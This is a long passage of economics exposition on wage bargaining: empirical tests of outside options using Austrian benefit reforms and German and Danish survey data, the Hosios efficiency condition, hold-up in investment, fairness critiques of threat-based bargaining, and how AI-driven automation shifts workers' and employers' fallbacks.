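Nash's formula predicts that a worker's pay rises when her alternatives improve, even if her job stays the same. Ordinary wage data can't show whether this happens, because when other employers in a town start paying more, business is usually good everywhere. Her own job probably yields more as well, and either change could explain her raise. Economists have therefore looked for events that improved workers' alternatives without changing their jobs. They have found that more generous unemployment benefits have almost no effect on the pay of people in work. Jobs at other firms matter more, though mainly for workers who know about them and whose employers are willing to negotiate.

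### Four benefit reforms in Austria

Austria raised unemployment benefits in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001, each time only for workers in a certain earnings range. The 1985 reform raised the maximum benefit by 29%, which helped only well-paid workers, while the 2001 reform helped roughly the lowest-paid third. Jäger and colleagues compared employed workers who would now get a higher benefit if they lost their jobs with workers in neighbouring earnings ranges, whose benefits had not changed. They drew about 890,000 observations of affected workers and 860,000 of unaffected ones from social security records.

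They measured how wage growth changed in both groups when the reform came in. If higher benefits strengthen workers' position, wage growth should have picked up more in the affected group. They ran the same comparison on earlier years without a reform and, as expected, found no clear effect. They also compared workers at the same firm, so that a good or bad year for the firm could not distort the result.

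Austria suits this test because workers who quit can draw unemployment benefits after four weeks, so the benefits are part of their fallback. In the United States, people who quit generally cannot claim them.

To work out how much wages should rise, let b be the benefit, w′ the wage in the worker's next job, and τ the share of her time after leaving that she would spend on benefits. If she works the rest of the time, her fallback is τb + (1 − τ)w′. With the employer's fallback at zero, Nash's formula becomes

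w = βp + (1 − β)[τb + (1 − τ)w′].

A higher benefit raises w′ too, because she will also bargain over her next job with that benefit behind her. If an extra $1 of benefit raises both wages by R, then R = (1 − β)[τ + (1 − τ)R], and so

R = (1 − β)τ / [1 − (1 − β)(1 − τ)].

Jäger and colleagues estimated that τ is about 10%, and they took β = 0.1 from research on rent sharing. With these values, the extra $1 is predicted to add 9 cents to the wage directly, and higher pay in later jobs brings the total to 48 cents. People also spend about 21% of their time after leaving a job neither working nor on benefits. Allowing for this weakens the effect of later jobs and lowers the prediction to 24 cents. The table applies both versions of the formula to other bargaining weights.

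| Worker's weight β | Predicted wage rise per extra $1 of benefit | Allowing for time without work or benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 cents | 24 cents |
| 0.2 | 29 cents | 18 cents |
| 0.5 | 9 cents | 8 cents |
| 0.75 | 3 cents | 3 cents |

Wages hardly moved. In the comparison between colleagues, the estimated response to an extra $1 was −0.7 cents after one year and −1.4 cents after two. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, and the margin of error excludes responses above 3.3 cents. Even that upper limit would imply a bargaining weight of about three quarters. Workers with that much power should also gain a lot when their firms become more productive, but in Austria an extra euro of value added per employee goes with only about 5 cents more in wage costs.

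The formula also predicts whose wages will respond most. Depending on their age, industry and work history, workers could expect to spend from 2% to nearly 20% of their time after a job loss on benefits. The predicted response rises from about 15 cents at the low end of that range to over 60 cents at the high end, but the actual response was close to zero for all of them. Nor was it consistently larger for women or manual workers, who may have less bargaining power, which would make their wages depend more on their fallbacks.

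### Why didn't pay respond?

Ignorance of the benefit rules doesn't seem to be the reason. In a 2006 survey, Austrian employees expected unemployment benefits to replace 64% of their pay on average, and recipients got 65%. Jäger and colleagues also found no larger response after two years or in firms where individual pay varied a lot from year to year, which is evidence against slow pay adjustment as the explanation.

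The evidence is weaker for people who had just changed jobs, whose pay is easier to reset. Among workers who went through unemployment before finding a new job, most estimates are below zero. But few workers did this, and some two-year estimates are too imprecise to rule out the predicted 24 cents. This gap matters because in standard search models the pay of new workers determines how many people firms hire.

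Agreements between unions and employers' associations cover about 95% of Austrian workers, so these workers may not bargain individually at all. However, the agreements mainly set minimum wages, and manufacturing firms paid over 20% more than the minimum on average. Jäger and colleagues also tested whether a firm raised everyone's pay when many of its workers gained better benefits. They estimated a response of 3 to 7 cents per $1 of extra benefits and could rule out a response above 16 cents.

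Their results for whole industries and occupations, the level at which Austrian unions negotiate, are less clear. With the fullest set of controls, the estimated responses are negative. With fewer controls, some of the one-year estimates are around 30 cents, within the predicted range. Jäger and colleagues discount these estimates because the same method finds effects in years without a reform, but in their published results this problem is statistically clear in only one of the four versions with fewer controls. They also looked at some of the agreements, mostly from around 2001, and saw no sign that unions had won larger increases for the affected groups. Still, the reforms are a better test of individual bargaining than of union bargaining.

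The results are easy to explain for people who already have a job. A worker who asks for a raise keeps earning her old wage during the talks, so her impasse income is that wage, not the unemployment benefit. Her threat to quit and claim the benefit isn't credible, because she would usually lose a large part of her pay. If each side's main threat is to hold out, as Hall and Milgrom argue, the benefit should hardly affect her wage. This doesn't explain the results for jobseekers, whose impasse income is the benefit.

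Competition between employers could also make benefits irrelevant to wages. In the model of Cahuc and colleagues, a good offer from a rival firm replaces unemployment as the worker's fallback. The wages of workers with no such offer should still respond to benefits. Jäger and colleagues found some sign of this among people who had recently been on benefits, with no response after one year but one of about 12 cents after two.

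### News of other jobs

For most people in work, a job at another firm is a more realistic alternative than unemployment. *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages* (Caldwell and Harmon, 2019) uses the fact that people often learn about jobs from former coworkers to study how such alternatives affect wages. Suppose two accountants do the same work at the same firm, but only one has former coworkers at a company that is expanding. She is more likely to hear that it is hiring. If her pay then rises faster than her colleague's, a change in the job they both do is unlikely to explain the difference.

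Caldwell and Harmon applied this idea to Danish records of each worker's monthly wages. Workers changed jobs more often and their wages grew faster when demand for labour rose at their former coworkers' current firms. Former coworkers tend to have similar skills, so higher demand for those skills might also have raised workers' value to their own employers. Detailed skill measures in the data help separate this effect from the effect of better alternatives.

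A worker's alternatives also depend on how many kinds of jobs would suit her. Caldwell and Danieli (2022), in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, measure this by looking at where similar people work. Suppose pharmacists in a large city work for many kinds of employer, while those on a remote island all work at one hospital. A city pharmacist would then have a higher "outside options index" than an island pharmacist doing identical work. Under the assumptions of their model, the index is enough to work out how outside options affect the pay of equally productive workers. It reflects the jobs a worker could plausibly get, but not whether she knows about them or has mentioned them to her employer.

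### Which employers bargain?

A better alternative can raise a worker's pay directly only if her employer is willing to adjust it. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, surveyed 772 German firms and nearly 10,000 full-time workers to find out how common this is. They counted a firm as bargaining if it would pay different wages to people in the same position whom it considered equally productive. A firm that asks applicants what salary they expect and adjusts its first offer accordingly counts, even if the two sides never haggle.

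| | Labour market entrants | Experienced non-managers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that bargain with new hires | 55% | 85% | 95% |
| Expected gap between the highest and lowest offers to ten equally qualified candidates | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Most that a typical firm would add to keep someone with an outside offer | 3% | 6% | 10% |

About 78% of workers at the surveyed firms held jobs where individual bargaining was possible. Earlier surveys of American workers and German employers found bargaining and fixed wages about equally common, but such surveys usually ask only about what happens after the first offer. In the German survey, 44% of firms thought that differences in first offers mattered at least as much for final pay as the negotiation that followed.

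Caldwell and colleagues found that a firm's productivity did not predict well whether it bargained. Firms were most flexible about pay for posts they were struggling to fill. Firms with a collective agreement or headquarters in eastern Germany were less flexible, even over managers' pay, which collective agreements usually don't cover.

A 5% gap on a weekly wage of 700 is only 35. If Nash's formula with equal weights explained that gap, the ten candidates' fallbacks would differ by at most 70. Real candidates' fallbacks probably differ by more, which suggests that employers take less account of alternatives than the formula implies.

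### What happens to an outside offer

Almost 3,000 of the German workers had received an offer from another firm in the previous six months. About 9% of them changed employers, 12% stayed and negotiated better pay, and 79% stayed without doing so. The survey may have missed some people who moved. But even when Caldwell and colleagues followed up later and counted every job change since the first survey as an accepted offer, at most 26% of offers led to a move.

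Some workers turned down a job only after several rounds of negotiation, which suggests that the two sides didn't know each other's limits. In the survey, 69% of personnel managers said the people who set pay at their firm knew general market wages but not what particular competitors paid.

Workers who thought they could easily find a better job were 9 percentage points more likely to have asked for a raise in the previous six months than colleagues in the same occupation and workplace who thought it would be hard. They were also 8 points more likely to have asked for one and got it. But they were no more likely to get a raise without asking, so good alternatives seem to help mainly when workers use them to ask for more. Willingness to take risks made a similar difference, which fits the prediction that risk-averse bargainers get less.

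When a worker moves straight from one job to another, her old job is part of her fallback. If she came from a high-paying firm, she should be able to bargain for more than an equally productive colleague from a lower-paying one. Sabrina Di Addario and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study of Italian employment records and found that the previous employer made no significant difference to the average worker's pay.

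In Germany, Caldwell and colleagues found that workers' pay was more closely related to what their previous employer paid at firms that bargain individually. They measured how much more each worker's previous employer paid than other firms did for similar workers. At firms that bargained, a 10% premium at the previous employer went with 2.3% higher starting pay in the new job and 0.5% higher current pay. At firms that did not, the same premium went with 0.9% higher starting pay and no significant difference in current pay. Caldwell and colleagues think the Italian result differs because industry-wide agreements in Italy leave less room for individual bargaining.

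Even the 2.3% is less than half of what Nash's formula gives with equal weights. If the old job were a worker's only fallback and paid about as much as the new one, 10% higher pay in the old job should raise her new wage by about 5%. Some of these workers had probably been unemployed between jobs, which would weaken the link between their old and new wages.

### A fallback has to be known

Nash assumed both sides know the threat point. Suppose a worker could earn 600 elsewhere but thinks she could earn only 400, and her employer has no reason to correct her. With equal bargaining weights, she settles for 700 instead of 800. If her weight were 0.1, the same mistake would cost her 180 instead of 100, so workers with less bargaining power lose more from it.

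Workers do misjudge their outside options, according to *Biased Beliefs about Outside Options*, a 2024 article by Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer. One reason may be that people judge the market by their own pay. Caldwell and colleagues point out that applicants who don't know what a position pays may base their salary expectations on what they earned before. A badly paid worker who does this will conclude that she has little to gain by looking elsewhere, so she may never find out that she is wrong.

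Coworkers are one source of better information. Lin, Miano and Mo (2024), in *Coworker Influence on Job Choice*, surveyed a representative sample of American employees and found that people judged pay in another industry more accurately if more of their current coworkers had experience there. This supports the idea behind the Danish study, that news from people one has worked with can change a worker's bargaining position even when the available jobs have not changed.

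The employer also has to believe that the alternative exists. It usually can't check a worker's claim that she could earn more elsewhere, and she has a reason to exaggerate. A written offer is harder to dismiss, and she also learns from it what at least one other firm would pay.

### When the wage is not negotiable

Some employers fix a wage for each job and offer it to anyone they consider suitable. Economists call this wage posting, even if the employer doesn't publish the wage. Only about 5% of online job advertisements in the United States state a specific wage, so applicants often can't tell in advance whether a wage is negotiable.

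Under wage posting, a worker's alternatives affect whether she takes the job but not what it pays, so Nash's formula doesn't describe her pay. The wage can still change if enough workers' alternatives change. In the earlier example of an employer that sets wages without bargaining, the most profitable wage was 700. The employer still pays 700 if the least that one worker would accept rises from 400 to 500, but the most profitable wage becomes 750 if everyone's minimum rises to 500.

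*Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?* uses data on people with two jobs to test whether posting or bargaining better describes how employers set pay. A raise in the second job makes the main job easier to give up, which strengthens the worker's position in the main job without making her more productive there. Pay in the main job should therefore rise if employers bargain, but if they post wages, it should stay the same and more people should leave.

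On average, pay in the main job rose only slightly. It rose for the best-paid quarter of workers, who were no more likely to leave. It didn't rise significantly for the lowest-paid quarter, but more of them left. German firms likewise bargain more with managers than with people starting their careers. Nash's formula with an individual fallback therefore probably describes a manager's pay better than a shop assistant's.

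Many wage-posting models also imply that wages should have risen noticeably, so they do not explain the Austrian results. Wage posting separates a worker's pay from her own benefit entitlement, but employers that recruit unemployed people should still have to pay more when many of them have better benefits. Jäger and colleagues note that in many wage-posting models, this pressure then spreads to better-paying firms, which compete for the same workers.

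### Women's pay where employers bargain

If pay depends on who asks and how much they ask for, people doing the same job can end up with different wages. In the German survey, women were 6 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation and workplace to have asked for a raise in the previous six months. They were also 6 points less likely to have asked for one and received it.

Caldwell and colleagues found that, among these workers, women earned about 5% less than men at firms that bargained individually, while there was no significant gap at firms that did not. The comparison includes relatively few workers at firms that don't bargain, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. In the main estimate, which also uses the records of workers who did not answer the survey, the gender gap is 3 percentage points larger at firms that bargain individually. Adjusting for hours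 worked hardly changed the result.

Women's fallbacks explain only part of the difference between how men and women bargain. On average, women have a narrower range of jobs to choose from, largely because they are less willing or able to commute far. The women in the survey also thought they had worse alternatives than men did, and were less willing to take risks. But when Caldwell and colleagues compared men and women who were alike in these respects, the differences in how they bargained shrank by at most 15%.

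Telling everyone what a job pays might not remove the difference between men and women. The survey asked workers to imagine applying for a job with an advertised salary range set relative to their current pay. Women were 4 percentage points less likely than men to name a figure in the upper half of the range or above it. They were 6 points less likely to go above the top of the range, which is a large difference because only 11% of all workers went that high.

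Giving women a smaller bargaining weight in Nash's formula would describe the gap without explaining it. Women may ask for less because they expect employers to refuse them or think worse of them for asking, and the survey doesn't show why firms grant some requests and refuse others. Firms that bargain may also differ in other ways that affect women's pay. There is therefore stronger evidence that the gap is larger under individual bargaining than there is that ending individual bargaining would close it.

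### Why a job offer can do what a benefit can't

The outside option principle can account for both findings. If a worker earns 700 a week, her employer can ignore a rise in her benefit entitlement from 400 to 450, or an offer of 650 from another firm, but it has to match an offer of 750 for similar work or risk losing her. The usual formula predicts some wage increase in all three cases.

Survey evidence on outside offers in Germany fits the principle fairly well, since most offers changed neither the worker's employer nor her pay. Many were probably no better than the worker's current job. But some workers may have had a better offer and never mentioned it, and others may have asked for a raise and been refused because their employer didn't believe they would leave. The survey can't separate these cases without recording the wage in each offer.

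An outside offer can also raise a worker's pay by changing what her employer thinks she is worth. If a competitor is willing to pay her 750, her employer may realise that it has undervalued her and pay her more for that reason, not because her fallback has improved. Caldwell and Harmon's method is less open to this alternative explanation because it relies on news of hiring at other firms, not on offers to particular workers.

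An unemployed person with no other offers has little to fall back on except the benefit, and the Austrian estimates are least precise for this group. Those estimates also cover only the two years after each reform. A lasting benefit increase for everyone could affect wages more than an increase for one earnings group, for example by gradually forcing firms to offer new recruits higher pay. Jäger and colleagues are therefore cautious about applying their result to other policies, and suggest that it may hold in the short run and for measures that help only some workers.

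## Does an unequal split cost jobs or investment, and is it unfair?

Once a worker and an employer are negotiating, an unequal split wastes nothing. In the running example, the surplus is 600 a week whether the wage is 460 or 700, and the wage only determines who gets it. This is true at every bargaining weight, because even the asymmetric Nash solution rules out any deal that both sides could improve on. But the wage that people expect also affects what they do before they negotiate, such as how many posts an employer advertises and whether either side invests in the job. (It can also affect employment afterwards, if a union settles only the wage and the employer then decides how many people to keep.)

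### How many vacancies should employers open?

Hosios (1990), in *On the Efficiency of Matching and Related Models of Search and Unemployment*, worked out which bargaining weight leads employers to open the right number of vacancies. The elasticity of matches with respect to unemployment, η, is the percentage by which hires rise when there are 1% more jobseekers. If doubling both jobseekers and vacancies doubles hires, then 1% more of both produces 1% more hires, so 1% more vacancies alone produces (1 − η)% more.

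The average vacancy has a chance M/v of finding a worker. But one more vacancy adds only (1 − η)M/v hires, because it takes some of its recruits from other employers. If each hire creates a surplus S and each vacancy costs κ, further vacancies are worth their cost until

κ = (1 − η)(M/v)S.

An employer doesn't care about the recruits that other employers lose, so it counts the whole chance M/v. On the other hand, it gets only a share 1 − β of the surplus. Employers therefore open vacancies until

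κ = (1 − β)(M/v)S.

The two conditions are the same when β = η, which economists call the Hosios condition. Fukui and Mukoyama (2025), in *Efficiency in Job-Ladder Models*, explain it as two errors that cancel out. Employers receive only part of the return on a vacancy, which leads them to open too few, but they also ignore the harm to other recruiters, which leads them to open too many. The same condition works for jobseekers, who also make it harder for each other to find work. One more jobseeker adds ηM/u hires and gets a share β of the surplus with probability M/u, so the private gain equals the social gain when β = η.

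Suppose a one-period labour market has 100 jobseekers (u), each hire creates a surplus of 10,000, and each vacancy (v) costs 2,500. The number of hires is half the square root of u × v, so η is ½. Employers open vacancies until they no longer expect a profit from another one.

| Worker's weight β | Vacancies | Hires | Total surplus minus cost of vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 324 | 90 | 90,000 |
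| 0.3 | 196 | 70 | 210,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 250,000 |
| 0.7 | 36 | 30 | 210,000 |

At β = 0.1, 40 more people find work than at β = 0.5. They add 400,000 to the surplus, but employers spend an extra 560,000 on vacancies to find them. At β = 0.7, employers spend 160,000 less on vacancies than at β = 0.5, but fewer hires reduce the surplus by 200,000. Competition between employers drives their expected profit to zero, so the last column also shows workers' total gain. Once β exceeds η, giving workers a larger share of the surplus from each job reduces that total.

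One half is the best weight here only because η is one half. If η were 0.7, the best weight would be 0.7. Hosios makes the same point about Peter Diamond's barter model, in which traders split their gains equally. That outcome is efficient only if both sides of the market contribute equally to making matches.

Bargaining itself doesn't push β towards η. Hosios notes that the two sides settle the wage after they have met, so it can't guide anyone's search. Wages can guide search if employers announce them in advance. In one of his examples, each firm posts its wage and workers then choose which firm to visit. The resulting wages fully reflect the crowding.

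### Do workers have too little power or too much?

*The Matching Function and Nonlinear Business Cycles* (Bernstein, Richter and Throckmorton, 2022) collects American estimates of the elasticity of hires with respect to vacancies. Most assume the elasticity is constant, and these range from 0.24 to 0.77. The efficient bargaining weight for workers is one minus the elasticity, so it could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.76. *Beyond Cobb-Douglas* drops the assumption and finds an elasticity that varies between 0.15 and 0.3 over the business cycle, which would put the efficient weight between 0.70 and 0.85.

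Rent-sharing studies suggest a weight of about a tenth, which is below all these values. Mengano (2025), in *Trends in Worker Bargaining Power*, finds that bargaining power has shifted towards firms in both the United States and France. An earlier version of the paper put workers' average weight at 17% in the United States and 25% in France. Mengano concludes that firms used their stronger position to hire more people than is efficient. This follows from the model, in which employers spend too much competing for recruits when they keep most of the surplus.

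Michaillat and Saez reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *u\* = √uv*. They consider the labour market efficient when there are as many jobseekers as vacancies. By that standard, American unemployment between 1930 and 2024 was generally too high, especially in recessions, and the efficient rate averaged 4.1%. They don't need to know β, because their test uses unemployment and vacancies instead. *Beveridgean Unemployment Gap* (2019) proves that a closely related test agrees exactly with the Hosios condition in the standard search model when the discount rate is zero.

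The disagreement is therefore probably more about the facts and the costs of recruiting than about what efficiency means. In the example above, equal numbers of jobseekers and vacancies are efficient only because a vacancy costs 2,500. If it cost 2,000, 156 vacancies for 100 jobseekers would be efficient. Recessions raise unemployment for reasons that have little to do with how workers and employers divide the surplus, so a low β doesn't guarantee that there are enough jobs.

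The Hosios condition may be too simple, because Fukui and Mukoyama show that it no longer guarantees efficiency when employed people also look for better jobs. A firm that poaches a worker destroys the job she leaves. If her old employer bids to keep her, as in the model of Cahuc and colleagues, the poacher has to pay for that loss through her wage. Even then, when an unemployed worker and an employer decide what their match is worth, they leave out the profit she could have brought a different employer if she had kept looking. This omission does no harm in the standard model, because she stops crowding out other jobseekers when she takes the job. That offset is lost if she keeps searching from her new job.

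The two sides then overvalue the match, and employers open too many vacancies even at β = η. With standard parameter values, unemployment is about one percentage point below the efficient rate. Fukui and Mukoyama warn that economists who assume the Hosios condition in such models will automatically find benefits from policies that discourage hiring, such as a tax on vacancies.

In *Efficiency in search and matching models*, Mangin and Julien change the condition in another way, for markets where the number of vacancies per jobseeker also affects how much a match produces. If more vacancies make the average match more valuable, employers should get a larger share than the original condition gives them.

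### Who invests if the other side shares the return?

Suppose the employer in the running example could buy a machine that adds 160 a week to the job's output. The machine costs 100 a week over its lifetime, and no other firm has any use for it. Buying it would create a net gain of 60 a week.

The employer has to pay for the machine before the wage talks. By then the money is spent whatever the two sides agree, so they bargain over the full 160. With equal weights, the wage rises by 80 and the employer keeps 80, which doesn't cover the cost of 100, so it doesn't buy the machine. Economists call this the hold-up problem. At β = 0.3, the employer would keep 112 and buy the machine.

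Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, showed that bargaining raises the firm's implicit cost of capital above the purchase price, and that this cost rises with the union's power. In the example, the employer behaves as if the machine cost 100/(1 − β) a week, which is 143 at β = 0.3 and 200 at β = ½.

Grout also found a critical level of power above which a union would be better off with less. Adding the original surplus of 600 to the example shows this. At a weight of 0.35, the employer buys the machine and the worker gains 35% of 760, or 266. At 0.4, the employer would keep only 96 of the machine's output, so it doesn't buy the machine and the worker gains 40% of 600, or 240. She would need a weight above 0.44 to make up the loss.

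A contract signed before the purchase would solve the problem if it stopped the worker from reopening the talks later. With equal weights, the two sides would share the net gain of 60, so the wage would rise by 30 and the employer would have 30 left after paying for the machine. Without that protection, the worker could do better by asking for 80 once the machine is in place. *Competition and Hold-ups* notes that economists generally trace hold-up to contracts that leave such gaps.

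The problem is also smaller when other firms want the machine. If the employer could rent it out for 60 a week without a deal, its fallback would rise by 60. It would then get that 60 plus half of the remaining 100, or 110 in total, and buying the machine would be profitable.

Workers face the same problem when they pay for their own training. Suppose a course costs the worker 100 a week, spread over the time she will use it, and adds 160 to her output with this employer but nothing anywhere else. The table compares her decision with the employer's decision about the machine.

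| Worker's weight β | Employer keeps from the machine | Employer buys it? | Worker keeps from the course | Worker takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 112 | Yes | 48 | No |
| 0.5 | 80 | No | 80 | No |
| 0.7 | 48 | No | 112 | Yes |

The employer invests only if β is below 0.375, and the worker only if it is above 0.625. There is therefore no value of β at which both invest, and at equal weights neither does. If the worker's course also raised what she could earn elsewhere by 100, she would keep 130 at equal weights and would take the course. Workers therefore have more reason to pay for a widely recognised qualification than for training in one company's software.

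Preventing hold-up can also conflict with the Hosios condition. In *Holdups and Efficiency with Search Frictions*, Acemoglu and Shimer (1999) modelled firms that invest before they find employees and bargain with them afterwards. The outcome is always inefficient, because firms invest the right amount only if workers have no bargaining power, but wages are then too low and too many firms enter the market. The conflict disappears if workers can see which jobs have more capital and direct their search towards them.

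In some cases, hold-up may do little damage. *Unobservable investment and the hold-up problem* analyses a buyer whose investment the seller can't see. If the seller makes all the offers in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently despite having no bargaining power. An employer may be in a similar position if its workers can't see it improve its production methods. *Is investment always lower, if it precedes the wage bargain?* describes firms that invest partly to show workers how productive they are. This motive can raise investment by more than hold-up lowers it.

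It is harder to say how much investment is lost to hold-up in practice. Dachis and Hebdon suggested that lower investment might explain why Canadian wages fell after bans on replacement workers, but this was a conjecture, not an estimate of the effect on investment. The theory also implies that workers with a bargaining weight of a tenth take only a tenth of the return. The employer in the example would keep 144 of the 160, so in firms like that, hold-up would stop only investments that barely pay for themselves.

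### When employers set the wage

Low worker power has led to more hiring in the cases so far, but it can reduce hiring when an employer sets the wage without bargaining. In the earlier example, each worker produces 1,000 and the most profitable wage is 700. If one more person is willing to work for each pound above 400, 300 people take the job at that wage. Someone who would work for at least 800 isn't hired, although she would produce 1,000, because the employer would have to raise everyone else's pay too.

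At a wage of 1,000, 600 people would work there. The wage of 700 therefore cuts employment by half, to 300, and loses a quarter of the gains the workers and the employer could have had together. A union or a minimum wage that raised pay to 800 would increase employment to 400. In the bargaining model, by contrast, a worker who has already found the job still takes it at a low wage, as long as the wage is above her fallback.

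Demirer and Rubens analyse this kind of trade-off between buyers and suppliers in general. They find that the outcome is efficient at exactly one level of buyer power. Under what they call monopsonistic bargaining, a more powerful buyer pushes down the price it pays, and output falls.

Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg (2026), in *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining*, used data on teachers in Pennsylvania from 2013 to 2019 to estimate a model in which each school district bargains with its local union. They found that if the districts set pay themselves, wages would average 7% below the social optimum, because only a few districts compete for the same teachers. Collective bargaining raises wages to 8% above the optimum.

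Districts differ widely around these averages. In 28% of them, salaries are lower than they would be if the public schools had no unions. Angerhofer and colleagues explain that when a union wins high pay in one district, that district hires fewer teachers, and those it turns away look for work in neighbouring districts. This can weaken the position of teachers the union doesn't represent.

A minimum wage is a blunt way to correct employers' power because firms differ in productivity. In the example, a minimum of 1,000 would remove the employer's power over pay, but a nearby firm whose workers produce 800 each would have to close. *Minimum Wages, Efficiency, and Welfare* (2025) estimates that the American minimum wage that most improves efficiency is below $8 an hour, with a benefit worth less than 0.2% of lifetime consumption. If the aim includes redistribution to poorer people, the best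 minimum rises to $11. The gain from redistribution is then slightly larger than the total benefit, because efficiency falls a little.

### Should a better threat earn a better wage?

An efficient split can still be unfair. In the vacancy example, 70 people gain 3,000 each when the weight is 0.3, and 30 people gain 7,000 each when it is 0.7. The total gain for workers is the same, but the people still looking for work would have good reason to prefer the lower weight.

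A similar question arises when two workers do the same job. In an earlier example, a worker with plenty of other income earned 693, while one who needed her whole fallback for rent and other commitments earned 600. These may well be the wages the two would negotiate. But most people would not accept desperation as a good enough reason for an arbitrator to award the second worker 93 less.

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used bargaining theory to arbitrate between two neighbours, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. Each would most like to play while the other is silent. Luke's worst outcome is both playing at once, which Matthew prefers to neither of them playing. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite gave him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

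The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) notes that Braithwaite started from Nash's bargaining problem but preferred a different rule for solving it. It also gives the payoffs, so we can work out the outcomes other rules would produce if both men play at once when they fail to agree.

| Rule | Matthew's evenings | Luke's evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 40 | 3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 27 | 16 |
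| Braithwaite | 26 | 17 |

Nash's rule gives Matthew nearly all the evenings because Luke is the more tolerant listener. Compared with both playing at once, an evening of Matthew's trumpet gives Luke half of his maximum possible gain, while an evening of Luke's piano gives Matthew only an eighth of his. Giving Matthew more evenings therefore reduces Luke's gain relatively little, and the product of their gains is largest when Luke hardly plays.

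Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired Braithwaite's attempt but doubted that his geometrical argument for comparing the neighbours' preferences would persuade them. He added that the calculations would have seemed less absurd if the example had been an arbitration between a union and a company.

John Rawls objected to dividing gains according to the strength of each side's threats. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) changed Braithwaite's example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin sonatas. Braithwaite's method would then let Matthew play whenever he liked. Rawls concluded, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He argued that people should first agree on general principles for judging such arrangements, without being able to tailor them to their own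 position. He considered a practice fair if nobody in it feels taken advantage of or forced to give in to claims they consider illegitimate.

Rawls did not object to game theory as an account of how rational egoists behave, so his argument gives no reason to doubt Nash's formula as a forecast of wages. In a later passage, which Otsuka (2025) quotes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls also rejected political power, wealth and natural endowments as a basis for political justice. But the passage is about the principles behind a society's basic institutions, so it does not show that a particular wage is unjust whenever one side had the better alternative.

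Defenders of bargaining theory reply that a fair rule must leave both sides willing to agree. An arbitrator who ignored fallbacks might award 600 to a worker who could earn 700 elsewhere, and the worker would leave. This is a good reason to treat fallbacks as limits on the wage, but a much weaker reason to let them determine where the wage falls within those limits, since in the running example both sides prefer any wage between 400 and 1,000 to no deal.

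The reply is stronger if arbitration is voluntary. An employer that expects to settle at 550 by bargaining won't agree to an arbitrator who is likely to award 700, though it might accept an award of up to 600 if the talks would cost it the equivalent of 50 a week. Unless arbitration is compulsory, then, the arbitrator has to stay fairly close to what bargaining would produce.

Fairness also depends on how a side got its threat. The philosopher David Gauthier, who based a theory of morality on bargaining, did not measure people's gains from the point where they do each other as much harm as they can. In the earlier example, the technician threatened to join a rival and the employer threatened to sue. Both threats were worth making only for their effect on the talks, and without them the wage would be 700 instead of 735. The technician's job offer of 400 would still count, because she could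 take it without trying to hurt anyone.

Binmore (2007) tries to bring the two approaches together. He argues that everyday fairness norms share the structure of Rawls's "original position", in which people agree on terms without knowing which role they will have. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the worker with rent due or the owner of the company would probably not choose a rule that pays the worker less because the worker needs the money more.

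## How do automation and AI change the two sides' positions?

An employer that can replace a worker with software gains a threat that can lower her wage even if the employer never carries it out. But the same software may help the worker produce more, which raises her wage. The next table adds these changes one at a time to the running example, with equal bargaining weights.

| | Job's output | Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | Wage | Worker's share of output |
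|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 700 | 70% |
| AI makes the worker more productive | 1,200 | 400 | 0 | 800 | 67% |
| The employer could also automate the job | 1,200 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 58% |
| The worker's alternatives also get worse | 1,200 | 300 | 200 | 650 | 54% |

In the second row, AI lets the worker produce 200 a week more, after the employer has paid for the AI, and the two sides share the gain equally. In the third row, the employer could also make 200 a week without her, so her wage falls back to 700 and the employer keeps all of the extra output. In the last row, other employers have automated similar jobs, so she could expect only 300 a week elsewhere.

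The worker's bargaining weight is one half in every row. People who say that AI reduces workers' "bargaining power" may therefore mean only that it changes the fallbacks. The remedies differ too, since retraining the worker for another occupation would improve her fallback but leave the employer's unchanged.

AI can improve an employer's fallback even if it can't do the whole job. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors. An AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by around 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience matched those with six. This helps novices but makes veterans easier to replace. If the assistant raises the employer's payoff from replacing a veteran with a novice by 200 a week, the veteran's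 wage falls by 100, unless the assistant also raises her own output.

### When does the threat to automate count?

The wages in the table are based on the assumption that the employer's 200 belongs in the threat point. Under the outside option principle, an alternative that the employer can take only by ending the talks for good affects the wage only if it is worth more than the profit the employer would get from bargaining. Suppose the job yields 1,200, the worker could leave for a job paying 400, and neither side has any income during the talks. Two equally patient bargainers would then split the 1,200 evenly.

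| Employer's profit if it automates | Wage by the usual formula | Wage by the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 600 |
| 200 | 700 | 600 |
| 600 | 500 | 600 |
| 700 | 450 | 500 |
| 800 | 400 | 400 |

By the principle, the threat of automation doesn't affect the worker's wage unless automating would earn the employer more than £600. Above that level, each extra pound of profit from automating lowers her wage by a pound. If automating would earn more than £800, the employer automates, because no wage would be acceptable to both.

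The type of technology probably affects which column is more accurate. An industrial robot is expensive to install and hard to return, so an employer that buys one has usually given up on a deal with the worker. But an employer can often rent AI by the month and use it while the talks go on. The money it earns this way is impasse income, and even a small amount lowers the wage. In the example, impasse income of 200 a week from AI would reduce the wage from 600 to 500.

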